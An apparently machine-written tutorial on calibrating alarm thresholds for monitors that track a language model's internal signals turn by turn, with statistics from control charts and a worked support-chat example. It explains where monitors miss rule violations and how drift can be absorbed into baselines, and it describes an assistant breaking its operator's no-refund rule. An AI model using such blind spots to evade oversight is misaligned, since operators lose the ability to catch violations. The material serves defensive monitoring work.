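# Setting alarm thresholds for internal drift signals in dialogue monitoring

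## What is measured at each turn, and what an alarm decides

Dialogue monitoring means watching a conversation between a person and a language model while it runs, so that an operator can step in when the model departs from its instructions. Many monitors use only the text. A monitor of internal signals computes a number from the model's internal state at every turn and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. This requires access to the model's internals, so in practice whoever hosts the model has to run the monitor.

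Every turn is worth monitoring because models tend to follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *StateWise* (2026) reports that over 240 test conversations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, followed 89% of the constraints in force at the first turn and 65% of those in force at the eighth.

### A support conversation with one standing rule

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support assistant. The shop starts each conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the customer does not see. The prompt is 300 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and includes the constraint that the assistant must never promise a refund, because only the billing team can approve one.

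A customer writes in about a table with a cracked leg. The conversation lasts 20 turns of 150 tokens each, where a turn is one message from the customer and the assistant's reply. The first seven turns deal with photographs and delivery dates. At turn 8 the customer mentions that the table was meant for her father, who has just died, and they talk about him for three turns. At turn 11 she comes back to the leg. At turn 15 she asks whether she will get her money back, and the assistant replies that she will, within five days. That reply is a violation, meaning that it breaks a constraint the model was meant to keep. The last five turns arrange the collection.

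The model produces each reply one token at a time. At every layer it holds a hidden state for each token, a list of several thousand numbers that encodes the token in its context. Each layer also has attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every token so far, with the weights summing to one, and mixes their content in those proportions. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts a label, such as "this user is attempting an attack".

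### Four numbers to read from the model

A per-turn statistic is one number computed from this internal state at each turn, so the table conversation has twenty. Four kinds recur in the literature.

The oldest of the four is the share of attention that falls on the system prompt. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and $\alpha_{j,i}$ is the weight that a head gives to token $i$ while the model generates from position $j$, the share is

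$$\pi(j)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\alpha_{j,i}.$$

Averaging $\pi(j)$ over the tokens of a reply gives one value per turn. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked $\pi(j)$ in one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. It stayed almost constant within each reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

Some of the fall in the prompt's share of attention is simple arithmetic. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the prompt $P/(P+n)$ after $n$ further tokens. In the table conversation, that share is 0.67 at the end of turn 1 and 0.09 at the end of turn 20, even though nothing is wrong. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found roughly this curve in the first layer of a small Qwen model, with swings of about 30% around it. Li and colleagues point out that the plateaus in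 LLaMA2-7B do not fit it, so the shape seems to depend on the head and on who is writing. Either way, a fixed lower limit on the share would mostly detect that a conversation is long.

A low share of attention on the system prompt does not necessarily mean weak compliance. Li and colleagues observed both a fall in attention to the prompt and a loss of adherence to it, but they measured adherence in a different model, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA2, and say the observation establishes only co-occurrence. Interventions make the link more plausible. When Li and colleagues forced extra attention onto the prompt, adherence improved, though general performance declined somewhat. Xiang got a similar result by biasing attention towards the instruction "answer only in French", which raised the proportion of fully French outputs from 31% to 94% in one small model. However, Xiang also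 found that raw attention weights are a misleading proxy for the prompt's influence. Trained models place a good deal of attention on a few tokens, known as attention sinks, that carry no prompt-specific information, and some of the prompt's influence is indirect, through later tokens that have already absorbed it.

A projection asks how far the hidden state lies along a chosen direction. With $\bar h_t$ for the average hidden state over the reply at turn $t$, and $v$ for the direction,

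$$p_t=\frac{\bar h_t\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The meaning of $p_t$ depends on the choice of $v$. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average hidden state for each. They subtracted the mean of the role-playing states from the model's state in its default role. The resulting axis runs from theatrical and fantastical characters at the low end to the ordinary helpful assistant at the high end, so a falling $p_t$ means the model is moving away from its default persona.

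When the score is computed also matters. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) projects onto directions for traits such as sycophancy and toxicity, but takes the hidden state $a_t$ at the last token of the user's message and computes $s_t=a_t\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert^2$. Dividing by the squared norm expresses the score in multiples of the trait vector's length. Because this score is available before the model starts its reply, an alarm based on it could in principle stop the promise at turn 15 of the table conversation, whereas an average over the reply is available only after the promise has been written.

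Distance needs no chosen direction. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, takes the hidden state $h_t$ at the last token each time the user has finished a message, with the whole conversation so far as input, and computes

$$d_t=\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert,\qquad C_t=\sum_{i=2}^{t}d_i.$$

The first quantity is the size of the latest step, and the second, $C_t$, is the path length, the total distance travelled. The idea is that an attacker who builds trust, then pivots, then escalates must move the model through several regions of its state space, which increases the path length even if every message looks innocent. But $C_t$ can never decrease, so a long harmless conversation also accumulates distance. In Kulkarni's data, a threshold on path length alone caught nearly every attack but also flagged between 29% and 62% of the benign conversations.

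The fourth statistic is a probe's risk score, a number between 0 and 1. The simplest version is a logistic function of the hidden state, $r_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b)$, with weights $w$ and offset $b$ learned from labelled examples. Kulkarni instead uses an ensemble of 300 decision trees. It takes the hidden state and five scalars as input: the latest step $d_t$, the path length $C_t$, the cosine similarity between successive states, the change in step size, and the mean step so far. It outputs $P_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)$, an estimated probability of adversarial intent.

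A risk score measures whatever its labels mark. Kulkarni's labels mark the phase of an attack (benign, pivoting or adversarial), and in one of the sample conversations the first turn labelled adversarial is the assistant's refusal. These labels are reasonable for detecting attacks but wrong for detecting whether the assistant broke its rules, since a model that refused every harmful request would still produce many positives.

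### The number moves, the behaviour changes, the rule breaks

The word "drift" has several meanings in this literature. Li and colleagues use it for a behavioural change, the loss of adherence to the prompt. *Drift No More?* (2025) separates context drift, the loss or corruption of relevant information in the conversation, from alignment drift, a departure from intended policies or values. For setting thresholds, it is more useful to define drift narrowly as a sustained change in the per-turn statistic away from its benign baseline, which is the distribution of that statistic in conversations without violations. Drift in this sense may occur without any change in the model's behaviour, and a change in behaviour may not break a constraint.

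At turn 8 of the table conversation, the statistic moves but the refund rule holds. In simulated conversations run by Lu and colleagues, the models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI, with no jailbreak involved. Emotional disclosure by the user was one of the triggers. The content of the latest user message predicted the next reply's position on the axis ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ about 0.10). So the projection mostly depends on what the user has just said. In the example, it should drop when the customer brings up her father and recover when she returns to the table leg, while the refund rule stays intact throughout.

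Distance has a cruder version of the same problem. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts optimised for a comment-labelling task with padding of matched length that had no task content. Both moved the hidden states of a small Gemma model substantially, but the optimised prompts improved the model's labelling and the padding made it worse. The distance moved therefore did not show whether a change of context was useful. These were single-turn tests, but in a monitored chat the context changes at every turn.

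Behaviour can also change without becoming a violation. Lu and colleagues had models adopt a role in one turn and asked them a harmful question in the next. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has adopted. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so closeness to that end is a more useful signal than distance from it. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, measures drift and violations separately. A language model grades persona drift on a fine scale, and a fixed program checks whether the output still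 obeys a simple format rule.

That leaves turn 15, where the rule breaks. The offending reply is courteous, on topic and thoroughly assistant-like, and there is no obvious reason for a projection on the Assistant Axis to register it at all. Attention might look like a better bet, since the broken rule sits in the prompt. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested something close to this. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and forbade the natural answer by name, as in asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". Among the prompts where the model was most inclined to use the forbidden word, attention was practically the same whether it broke the rule or kept it:

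| Share of attention on | Rule broken | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| the forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| the words "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| the question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

A monitor on attention would not have detected these failures. They did show in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the probability of the forbidden word ended at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. Rana notes that some of this gap is built in, because a model that outputs a word must have given it a high probability. Using this signal also requires knowing in advance which word to look for. The result shows that a model can break a rule without any loss of attention to it, but the instruction here was only one line old, so the result does not settle how attention behaves when a rule is fourteen turns back.

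Asking the model whether it is following a constraint doesn't help much either. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports a persistent gap between recall and compliance, with models restating a constraint and breaking it anyway. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found the opposite mismatch for constraints taught by fine-tuning. Training raised compliance from 4% to 90%, but the models became worse at stating the rule they were following. A probe on their hidden states predicted the avoided items only 6.4 percentage points better than a guess from base rates. Compliance, self-report and internal signals are different measurements, so a threshold on an internal signal needs checking against labelled replies before its alarms are treated as violations.

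### The decision rule and its outcomes

The rule itself is short. Raise an alarm at turn $t$ if $x_t>\theta$, where $x_t$ is the per-turn statistic and $\theta$ the threshold. For the attention share and the Assistant Axis projection, where low values are the suspicious ones, flip the sign first. Kulkarni flags a whole conversation if $P_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)$ exceeds $\theta$ at any turn, with $\theta$ left at 0.5 and never tuned. More elaborate rules apply the threshold to a sum built up over turns, but they too end in an alarm or no alarm, and the truth is also one of two things:

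| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | correct alarm | false alarm |
| No alarm | miss | correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of conversations containing a violation, real drift or an attack, depending on what the study set out to find, that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate can be per turn (the share of benign turns that raise an alarm) or per conversation (the share of benign conversations with at least one alarm). The unit has to be stated because a 20-turn conversation gives the monitor 20 chances to raise a false alarm.

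Whether an alarm is correct can depend on whether results are counted by turn or by conversation. Suppose that a monitor on the projection raises an alarm at turn 8 of the table conversation, when the customer mentions her father, but not at turn 15, where the violation occurs. That is a false alarm and a miss if we count by turn, but a correct alarm if we count by conversation, because the conversation contains a violation and the monitor flagged it. The alarm would even look like an early warning. Kulkarni defines lead time as the number of turns by which the first alarm precedes the first adversarial turn, and the same subtraction here gives seven turns. A detection rate counted by conversation therefore includes some lucky detections, and these become more common as the monitor raises more alarms for other reasons.

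Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed violations, and lowering it does the reverse. The table below gives invented results for ten conversations, four of which contain a violation. Each conversation's score is the highest risk score it reached at any turn.

| Conversation | Violation | Highest score | θ = 0.65 | θ = 0.50 | θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.92 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
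| B | yes | 0.71 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| C | no | 0.62 | – | alarm | alarm |
| D | yes | 0.55 | – | alarm | alarm |
| E | no | 0.48 | – | – | alarm |
| F | no | 0.35 | – | – | alarm |
| G | yes | 0.30 | – | – | alarm |
| H | no | 0.22 | – | – | – |
| I | no | 0.15 | – | – | – |
| J | no | 0.08 | – | – | – |
| **Detection rate** | | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **False-alarm rate** | | | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

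Each of the last three columns shows an operating point, which is the detection rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold. A shop with one person to review alarms might choose the first. If a wrongly promised refund were very expensive, the shop might accept the third's false alarms.

Research papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The four positive and six benign conversations give 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B outscore all six benign conversations, D outscores five and G three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank the cases and doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is a fair way to compare two statistics before choosing a threshold for either.

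AUROC doesn't measure whether a given threshold is in the right place. Halving every score in the table would leave the ranking and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, but the highest score would then be 0.46, so a monitor with its threshold at 0.50 would never raise an alarm. Real results show less extreme gaps between AUROC and detection rate. On logs of real chats, Kulkarni's probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 computed over turns, yet at the default threshold they caught only 52% to 58% of the adversarial conversations.

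## What counts as normal in a benign conversation

Whether a risk score of 0.5 or an attention share of 0.09 is high or low depends on the values that ordinary conversations produce. The first step in setting a threshold is therefore to estimate the benign baseline from a calibration set, a collection of benign conversations not used to build or test the detector.

The usual way to express how far a turn lies from the baseline is a z-score,

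$$z_t=\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x_t$ is the per-turn statistic, $\mu$ the mean of the benign values and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, or spread. A few extreme values can distort both. The robust version uses the median $m$ in place of the mean, and in place of the spread the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from $m$:

$$z_t=\frac{x_t-m}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}_i\,|x_i-m|.$$

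The factor 1.4826 scales the median absolute deviation (MAD) to match the standard deviation $\sigma$ when the data follow a normal distribution. For example, five benign readings might be 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.29 and their standard deviation is 0.17, so a new reading of 0.30 is well within one standard deviation of the mean. Their median is 0.22 and their scaled MAD is 0.015, so the same reading is more than five scaled MADs above the median.

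Neither formula specifies which benign values to use. An operator can use values from all turns together, only from turns at the same position in a conversation, from the conversation's own first turns, or from a fixed text such as the system prompt.

### One mean for all turns, or one for each turn number

Pooling every turn of the calibration set into one $\mu$ and one $\sigma$ is the simplest choice. It uses all the data and works if the statistic doesn't depend on how long the conversation has run, but attention to the system prompt does depend on that.

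In the furniture shop's conversations, if attention is spread evenly, the prompt's share is $300/(300+150t)$ at the end of turn $t$. If benign conversations scatter around this curve with a spread of 0.01 at every turn, the pooled mean over 20 turns is 0.22 and the pooled spread is 0.15. Nearly all of that pooled spread comes from the fall in the prompt's share as the conversation gets longer.

A textbook limit of two spreads below the mean would lie at −0.08. An attention share can't be negative, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. The shop could instead choose the threshold that flags 5% of benign turns, which is 0.090, or 0.87 spreads below the mean. The overall rate is then correct, but all the false alarms come late in the conversation. The alternative is to give each turn number its own mean and spread,

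$$z_t=\frac{x_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

and to raise an alarm when $z_t$ falls below −1.64. That gives 5% at every turn:

| Turn | Average benign share | False alarms with one mean | False alarms with a mean per turn number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0% | 5% |
| 17 | 0.105 | 6% | 5% |
| 18 | 0.100 | 16% | 5% |
| 19 | 0.095 | 30% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.091 | 46% | 5% |

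The single mean also misses real changes early in a conversation. If the share at turn 5 suddenly halves to 0.14, it is still well above 0.090, so no alarm goes off, even though the share is 14 spreads below the mean for turn 5. The robust version works the same way but uses the median and MAD of the benign values at turn $t$.

Comparing each turn with the benign mean for that turn number removes any trend that benign conversations share, including one the operator would want to know about. *StateWise*, for example, measured a steady loss of compliance over eight turns. Excluding conversations with violations keeps part of such a loss out of the baseline, but a general weakening of compliance that has not yet led to a violation still counts as normal.

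Turn number is also only a rough proxy for what moves the statistic. Attention share depends on the number of tokens, so if a customer pastes a 1,500-token order history at turn 2, the share at turn 5 will be 0.12, which is 17 spreads below the mean for that turn, even though nothing is wrong. Dividing the share by its expected value, $P/(P+n)$, would handle this case better. For the Assistant Axis, the topic matters more, and a turn-10 average across coding and therapy-like conversations would not describe either kind.

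Data are also sparse at late turns, because few conversations get that far. When Lu and colleagues averaged projections by turn, they left out any turn number with fewer than ten conversations. A monitor can't skip a late turn such as turn 20, but it could pool data from neighbouring turns, since the benign curve is usually flattest late in a conversation.

### Whether the level settles

If a statistic levels off after a few turns, a single mean is enough for the later turns. *Drift No More?* (October 2025) reports this kind of leveling off. It tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. This signal describes the model's output rather than its internal state, and computing it requires a second model.

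In one experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed limits on format, tone and length, while the user pushed for an ever more casual style. In another they played customers in simulated retail and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. To estimate where it settled, *Drift No More?* fitted the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}.$$

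The expected change is zero at $D^*=-a/b$. In the rewriting task, the estimate of $D^*$ was 14.8 for Llama-3.1-70B and 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Reminding the models of their goal lowered the estimate to 17.6 for the 8B model but raised it slightly, to 15.7, for the 70B model.

*Drift No More?* interprets the negative slopes $b$ as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards equilibrium. But the slopes for the two Llama models were −1.05 and −1.43, and independent noise around a constant would produce a slope of −1 without any such force, because a high value tends to be followed by an ordinary one. Each eight-turn conversation also provides only seven changes. The result is good evidence against runaway growth over eight turns but weak evidence about the mechanism. The mechanism hardly matters for a baseline, since a constant level with independent noise is the easiest case to describe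 with a single mean.

A settled level isn't necessarily benign. *Drift No More?* gives an example from its rewriting task in which Llama-3.1-8B kept to a 130-word limit at the first turn, then wrote 170 and 160 words at the next two. With a baseline estimated on such a plateau, the overruns would count as normal. The level also differs between models, so each needs its own estimate. The paper reports divergences on very different scales in different parts, so its absolute figures are a poor guide for setting thresholds elsewhere.

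Other measures of drift don't settle so quickly. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. Every four turns, language-model judges rated the symptoms displayed on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. As Leins and colleagues point out, this measures change from the start of the conversation, whereas *Drift No More?* compares each turn with an outside reference, so the two results are compatible. An operator has to plot the chosen statistic over benign conversations before assuming that it plateaus.

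### The conversation's own first turns

A conversation can also supply its own baseline. With the first $k$ turns as the reference period,

$$z_t=\frac{x_t-\bar x_{1:k}}{s_{1:k}},$$

where $\bar x_{1:k}$ and $s_{1:k}$ are the mean and spread of those turns. This corrects for lasting differences between conversations, such as a user who always writes at length or a subject that keeps the projection low throughout. A robust version with the median and MAD of the same turns is possible, but with three or four values it can break down, since the MAD is zero whenever most of them are equal.

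This baseline doesn't correct for a shared trend. In the attention example, the first three turns have a mean of 0.52 and a spread of 0.13, so the twentieth turn of a faultless conversation lies 3.2 spreads below its own start. The two corrections can be combined by subtracting the benign mean for the turn number first. With $r_t=x_t-\mu_t$,

$$z_t=\frac{r_t-\bar r_{1:k}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the numerator across the calibration set. Only the offset then comes from the conversation itself.

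Leins and colleagues used a similar mixture. They took each conversation's first rating as its reference and based the threshold on the spread of first ratings among conversations without intervention, about 4.3 points. Conversations that crossed the threshold received a corrective prompt, at up to five checkpoints each. The median conversation received three, four or five prompts, depending on the kind of prompt, and Leins and colleagues concluded that the monitoring was not very selective. This is unsurprising, since the typical uncorrected conversation fell by 21 points. The spread of first ratings is also a questionable basis for the threshold, because it measures how much conversations differ from one another at the start, whereas the threshold needs to reflect how much a stable conversation varies from its own first rating.

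Drift that begins in the first turn is harder to deal with because it becomes part of the reference period. If a user opens with a role-play prompt that pulls the model away from its default persona, that state becomes the baseline, and a return to ordinary behaviour would look like drift. Leins and colleagues note that their correction could similarly preserve an inaccurate opening. Early drift is a practical concern because the decline in Şenol's 100-turn dialogues began at once.

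Nothing inside the conversation can reveal this, so the monitor has to use outside data. It can compare the first $k$ turns with the calibration set's values for the same turn numbers, and use those turns as a reference only if they fall within the normal range. This check catches a large displacement but misses one no bigger than the usual difference between two users. A tighter check would flag the users whose differences this baseline is meant to accommodate.

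Some methods keep updating the reference as the conversation continues. They come from control charts, a family of methods that factories developed to decide when a stream of measurements has changed. A self-starting chart compares each new reading with the mean and spread of all earlier ones:

$$W_n=\frac{X_n-\hat\mu_{n-1}}{\hat\sigma_{n-1}}.$$

Lombard and Hawkins (2019) explain in *CUSUM Average Run Length* that a self-starting chart can begin after only three warm-up readings and then improve its estimates as it goes. This suits a monitor that follows one number per turn, but not one that follows raw hidden states. Self-starting charts for several measurements at once typically need more warm-up readings than there are measurements, according to *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021), which proposes a chart without that requirement. A hidden state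 contains several thousand numbers, and few conversations have that many turns.

Updating the running mean and spread can hide a change, a problem that Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, calls shift absorption. If the chart doesn't raise an alarm soon after the change, the changed readings enter the running mean and spread, and the signal fades. Suppose ten benign turns have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the mean then moves to 2 and stays there, with the same spread. At first, a reading of 2 scores 2. After ten changed turns, the running mean has reached 1 and the running spread about 1.4, so the same reading scores only 0.7, although the model is as far from normal as before.

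Even when the normal level is known in advance, a chart needs some readings to establish the scale of the noise. Lombard and van Zyl (2017), in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs*, tested a chart that replaces readings with their ranks and so needs no estimate of the spread. Detection took about as long as theory predicted when the change came after 50 readings, but few customer conversations last that many turns. When the change was present from the first reading, detection took substantially longer.

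### The system prompt as a reference text

A fixed text avoids dependence on the user's opening. In May 2026, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector that takes its baseline from the system prompt. The signal is token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t}).$$

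The detector targets adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm has optimised to make the model comply with a harmful request. Such a suffix tends to raise the entropy $H$ throughout, even when it reads fluently. The detector records $H$ at every token of the system prompt and computes the median and the scaled median absolute deviation. It uses these to standardise $H$ at each token of the user's message. It keeps a running total of the standardised values, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

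The test used 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 benign ones on each of six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose benign prompts that matched the more fluent attacks in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, which made overall perplexity useless as a detector. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the detection rate. The entropy detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and the best detector based on perplexity in short windows scored between 0.74 and 0.83. Half the prompts were attacks, so raising an alarm on every prompt would score 0.67.

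The system prompt supplied a scale for these scores but no threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned the threshold on labelled prompts to maximise F1. In a separate test on one model, thresholds tuned this way flagged 83% to 84% of attacks and 18% to 29% of benign prompts. They say calibration still requires a corpus of benign traffic.

The system prompt may also be the wrong centre. Adding half a spread to every token's score before summing improved F1 on all six models. User text may have somewhat lower entropy than the system prompt, in which case the addition corrects a bias. But the addition also makes the total grow with message length, and attack prompts carry an extra suffix, so the detector may partly have been measuring length.

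This baseline adapts automatically to a new model or system prompt, but it ignores variation among users. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend auditing false alarms across languages and domains, because unusual benign text can also differ from the prompt. The method works on tokens within one prompt. Applying it to turns would mean comparing the model's replies with the instructions it reads, and the two may differ in entropy for reasons unrelated to drift. The method fails for attention to the system prompt because the model has nothing else to attend to while reading that prompt, so the share of attention is 1 at every token and the spread is zero.

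### Percentiles, and benign data with violations in it

An operator can set the threshold at a percentile of the benign values, such as the 99th for a per-turn false-alarm rate of 1%, instead of calculating it from their mean and spread. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the threshold depends heavily on which benign data the operator uses.

Lu and colleagues used a percentile for a related purpose, in a method they call activation capping. It pushes the hidden state $h$ back up along the Assistant Axis $v$ whenever the projection drops below a floor $\tau$:

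$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

The value of $\tau$ is the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 responses in which the models answered questions either as the default assistant or in character. It was chosen over the 1st, 50th and 75th percentiles because it gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving scores on capability benchmarks.

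That makes $\tau$ a good setting for an intervention and a bad one for an alarm. The data mix ordinary replies with role-play, so the 25th percentile doesn't correspond to any false-alarm rate on benign turns. Lu and colleagues also say that the average default-assistant response lies at about the same point, which means that an alarm at $\tau$ would flag something like half of all ordinary replies. (The placement is odd in itself, since role-play should lie below the assistant on this axis. Anyone reusing the rule should recompute it.)

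Calibration data can also contain violations that nobody noticed. The conversation about the cracked table is a likely example. The customer leaves satisfied and the assistant is polite throughout, so the conversation is labeled benign unless someone checks the refund promise against the rules.

The damage depends on how the operator sets the threshold. Suppose 5% of the turns in a calibration set come from unnoticed drift and lie, on average, five spreads above the benign mean, with the same scatter as the benign turns. If calibrated on clean data, a threshold three spreads above the mean would detect 98% of such turns.

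| Threshold set from the contaminated data | Where it really lies, in benign spreads | Drifted turns detected |
|---|---|---|
| mean plus 3 spreads | 4.7 | 62% |
| median plus 3 scaled MADs | 3.3 | 96% |
| 99th percentile | 5.8 | 20% |

The drifted turns inflate the ordinary spread by almost half but barely affect the median and the MAD. The percentile is affected most, because the top 1% of the data consists entirely of drifted turns. Control-chart research treats contaminated reference data as a separate problem, and the dissertation *EWMA Control Charts in SPM* devotes a part to it, beginning with robust estimators. Robust estimates help only while less than half of the data is contaminated. If most conversations drift by turn 15, the median for turn 15 is a drifted value. The more direct remedy is to read a random sample of the calibration set and its highest-scoring turns.

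### How many benign turns are enough

Even with clean data, the estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are somewhat off, and the false-alarm rate changes with them. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, give the exact relation for normally distributed readings. If the monitor raises an alarm when a reading exceeds the estimated mean $\hat\mu$ by $c$ estimated spreads $\hat\sigma$, the real false-alarm rate is

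$$p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\hat\sigma+\hat\mu-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An estimated mean or spread that is too low brings the threshold closer to the benign readings and raises $p$. For $c=2.33$, which should give 1%, the formula works out roughly as follows:

| Independent benign readings | One calibration set in ten gives a rate above | One in ten gives a rate below |
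|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Finer baselines leave fewer readings for estimating each mean. A hundred conversations of 20 turns supply 2,000 readings for a single mean but only 100 for each turn number. A separate baseline for each turn is worth using if the trend it removes is large compared with the estimation error it adds. In the attention example, the trend is far larger than the error. For a statistic that hardly changes after turn 3, splitting the data by turn mostly adds noise.

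Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001) found in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* that estimation error can substantially increase false alarms and also reduce sensitivity at the same time.

Errors in the estimated mean affect methods that add up evidence over time more, because even a small error enters the sum at every turn. Gandy and Kvaløy simulated a running total with a threshold that should allow an average of 100 benign readings before the first false alarm. When the mean was estimated from 1,000 reference readings, that average still varied substantially from one reference sample to the next. Lombard and Hawkins likewise say that running-total methods need many hundreds of reference readings. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which deals with short production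 runs, recommends at least 100 reference samples, each a small group of measurements, when the false-alarm guarantee has to be firm.

An operator has only one calibration set, so a threshold tuned to give the right false-alarm behaviour on average over all possible sets may still work badly for that operator. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes the general point that an average doesn't show how often a deployed chart meets its minimum requirement. In Gandy and Kvaløy's example, tuning for the average left more monitors with frequent false alarms. A few samples happened to give very long runs between false alarms, which pulled the average up, so the correction lowered the threshold.

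Their solution is a bootstrap. The operator resamples the calibration set many times with replacement, computes a threshold from each resample, and measures how far it falls short of the threshold that would be right if the real set were the whole population. Raising the actual threshold enough to cover 90% of these shortfalls gives the monitor about a 90% chance of staying within its target false-alarm rate. In their simulations, this delayed detection only modestly.

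Lombard and Hawkins defend using the average for self-starting charts. Each run of such a chart begins with new warm-up readings, so an unlucky warm-up spoils only that run, and the errors even out across runs. The same reasoning applies when the baseline comes from each conversation's own first turns, but not when it comes from a shared calibration set, where one bad estimate affects every conversation until somebody recalibrates.

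A short warm-up has its own price. With three warm-up turns, a limit of 2.33 estimated spreads produces false alarms at the fourth turn about 9% of the time instead of 1%. The self-starting chart corrects for this exactly, provided the readings are normal and independent, by converting $W_n$ with Student's t distribution $F_{n-2}$:

$$U_n=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(F_{n-2}\!\left(W_n\sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\right)\right).$$

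If a monitor estimates both the mean and the spread from a conversation's own warm-up turns, a reading at turn 4 must lie 8 estimated spreads from the mean to reach the 1% level. The threshold falls to 4.1 spreads after five warm-up turns and 3.0 after ten, but by then half of a 20-turn conversation is over. Taking the spread from the calibration set and only the mean from the conversation avoids most of this loss of sensitivity.

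All these figures assume independent readings, but turns within a conversation share a user, a topic and a growing context. As a result, 2,000 turns from 100 conversations carry less information than 2,000 unrelated readings. A bootstrap for dialogue should therefore resample whole conversations, and the number of conversations is a safer measure of a calibration set's size than the number of turns.

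## False alarms per turn, per conversation and over time

The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on whether it applies to each turn or each conversation. At 5% per turn, most of the furniture shop's 20-turn conversations would raise at least one false alarm, compared with one in twenty at 5% per conversation.

### From one turn to a whole conversation

Let $p$ be the per-turn false-alarm rate and $n$ the number of turns. A benign turn passes without an alarm with probability $1-p$. If the turns are independent, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the per-conversation false-alarm rate is

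$$R=1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Per-turn rate | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

Real turns are not independent. A customer with an unusual way of writing may push the statistic up at every turn. For dependent turns, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits

$$p\le R\le\min(1,np).$$

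At 5% per turn and 20 turns, the per-conversation false alarm rate can be anything from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if the false alarms all fall in the same few conversations, which then raise one at every turn, and 100% if no conversation has more than one. Dividing the per-conversation target by the number of turns always keeps the rate within the target. For example, a rate of 0.25% per turn can't exceed 5% over 20 turns. But if false alarms cluster in the same conversations, the resulting threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

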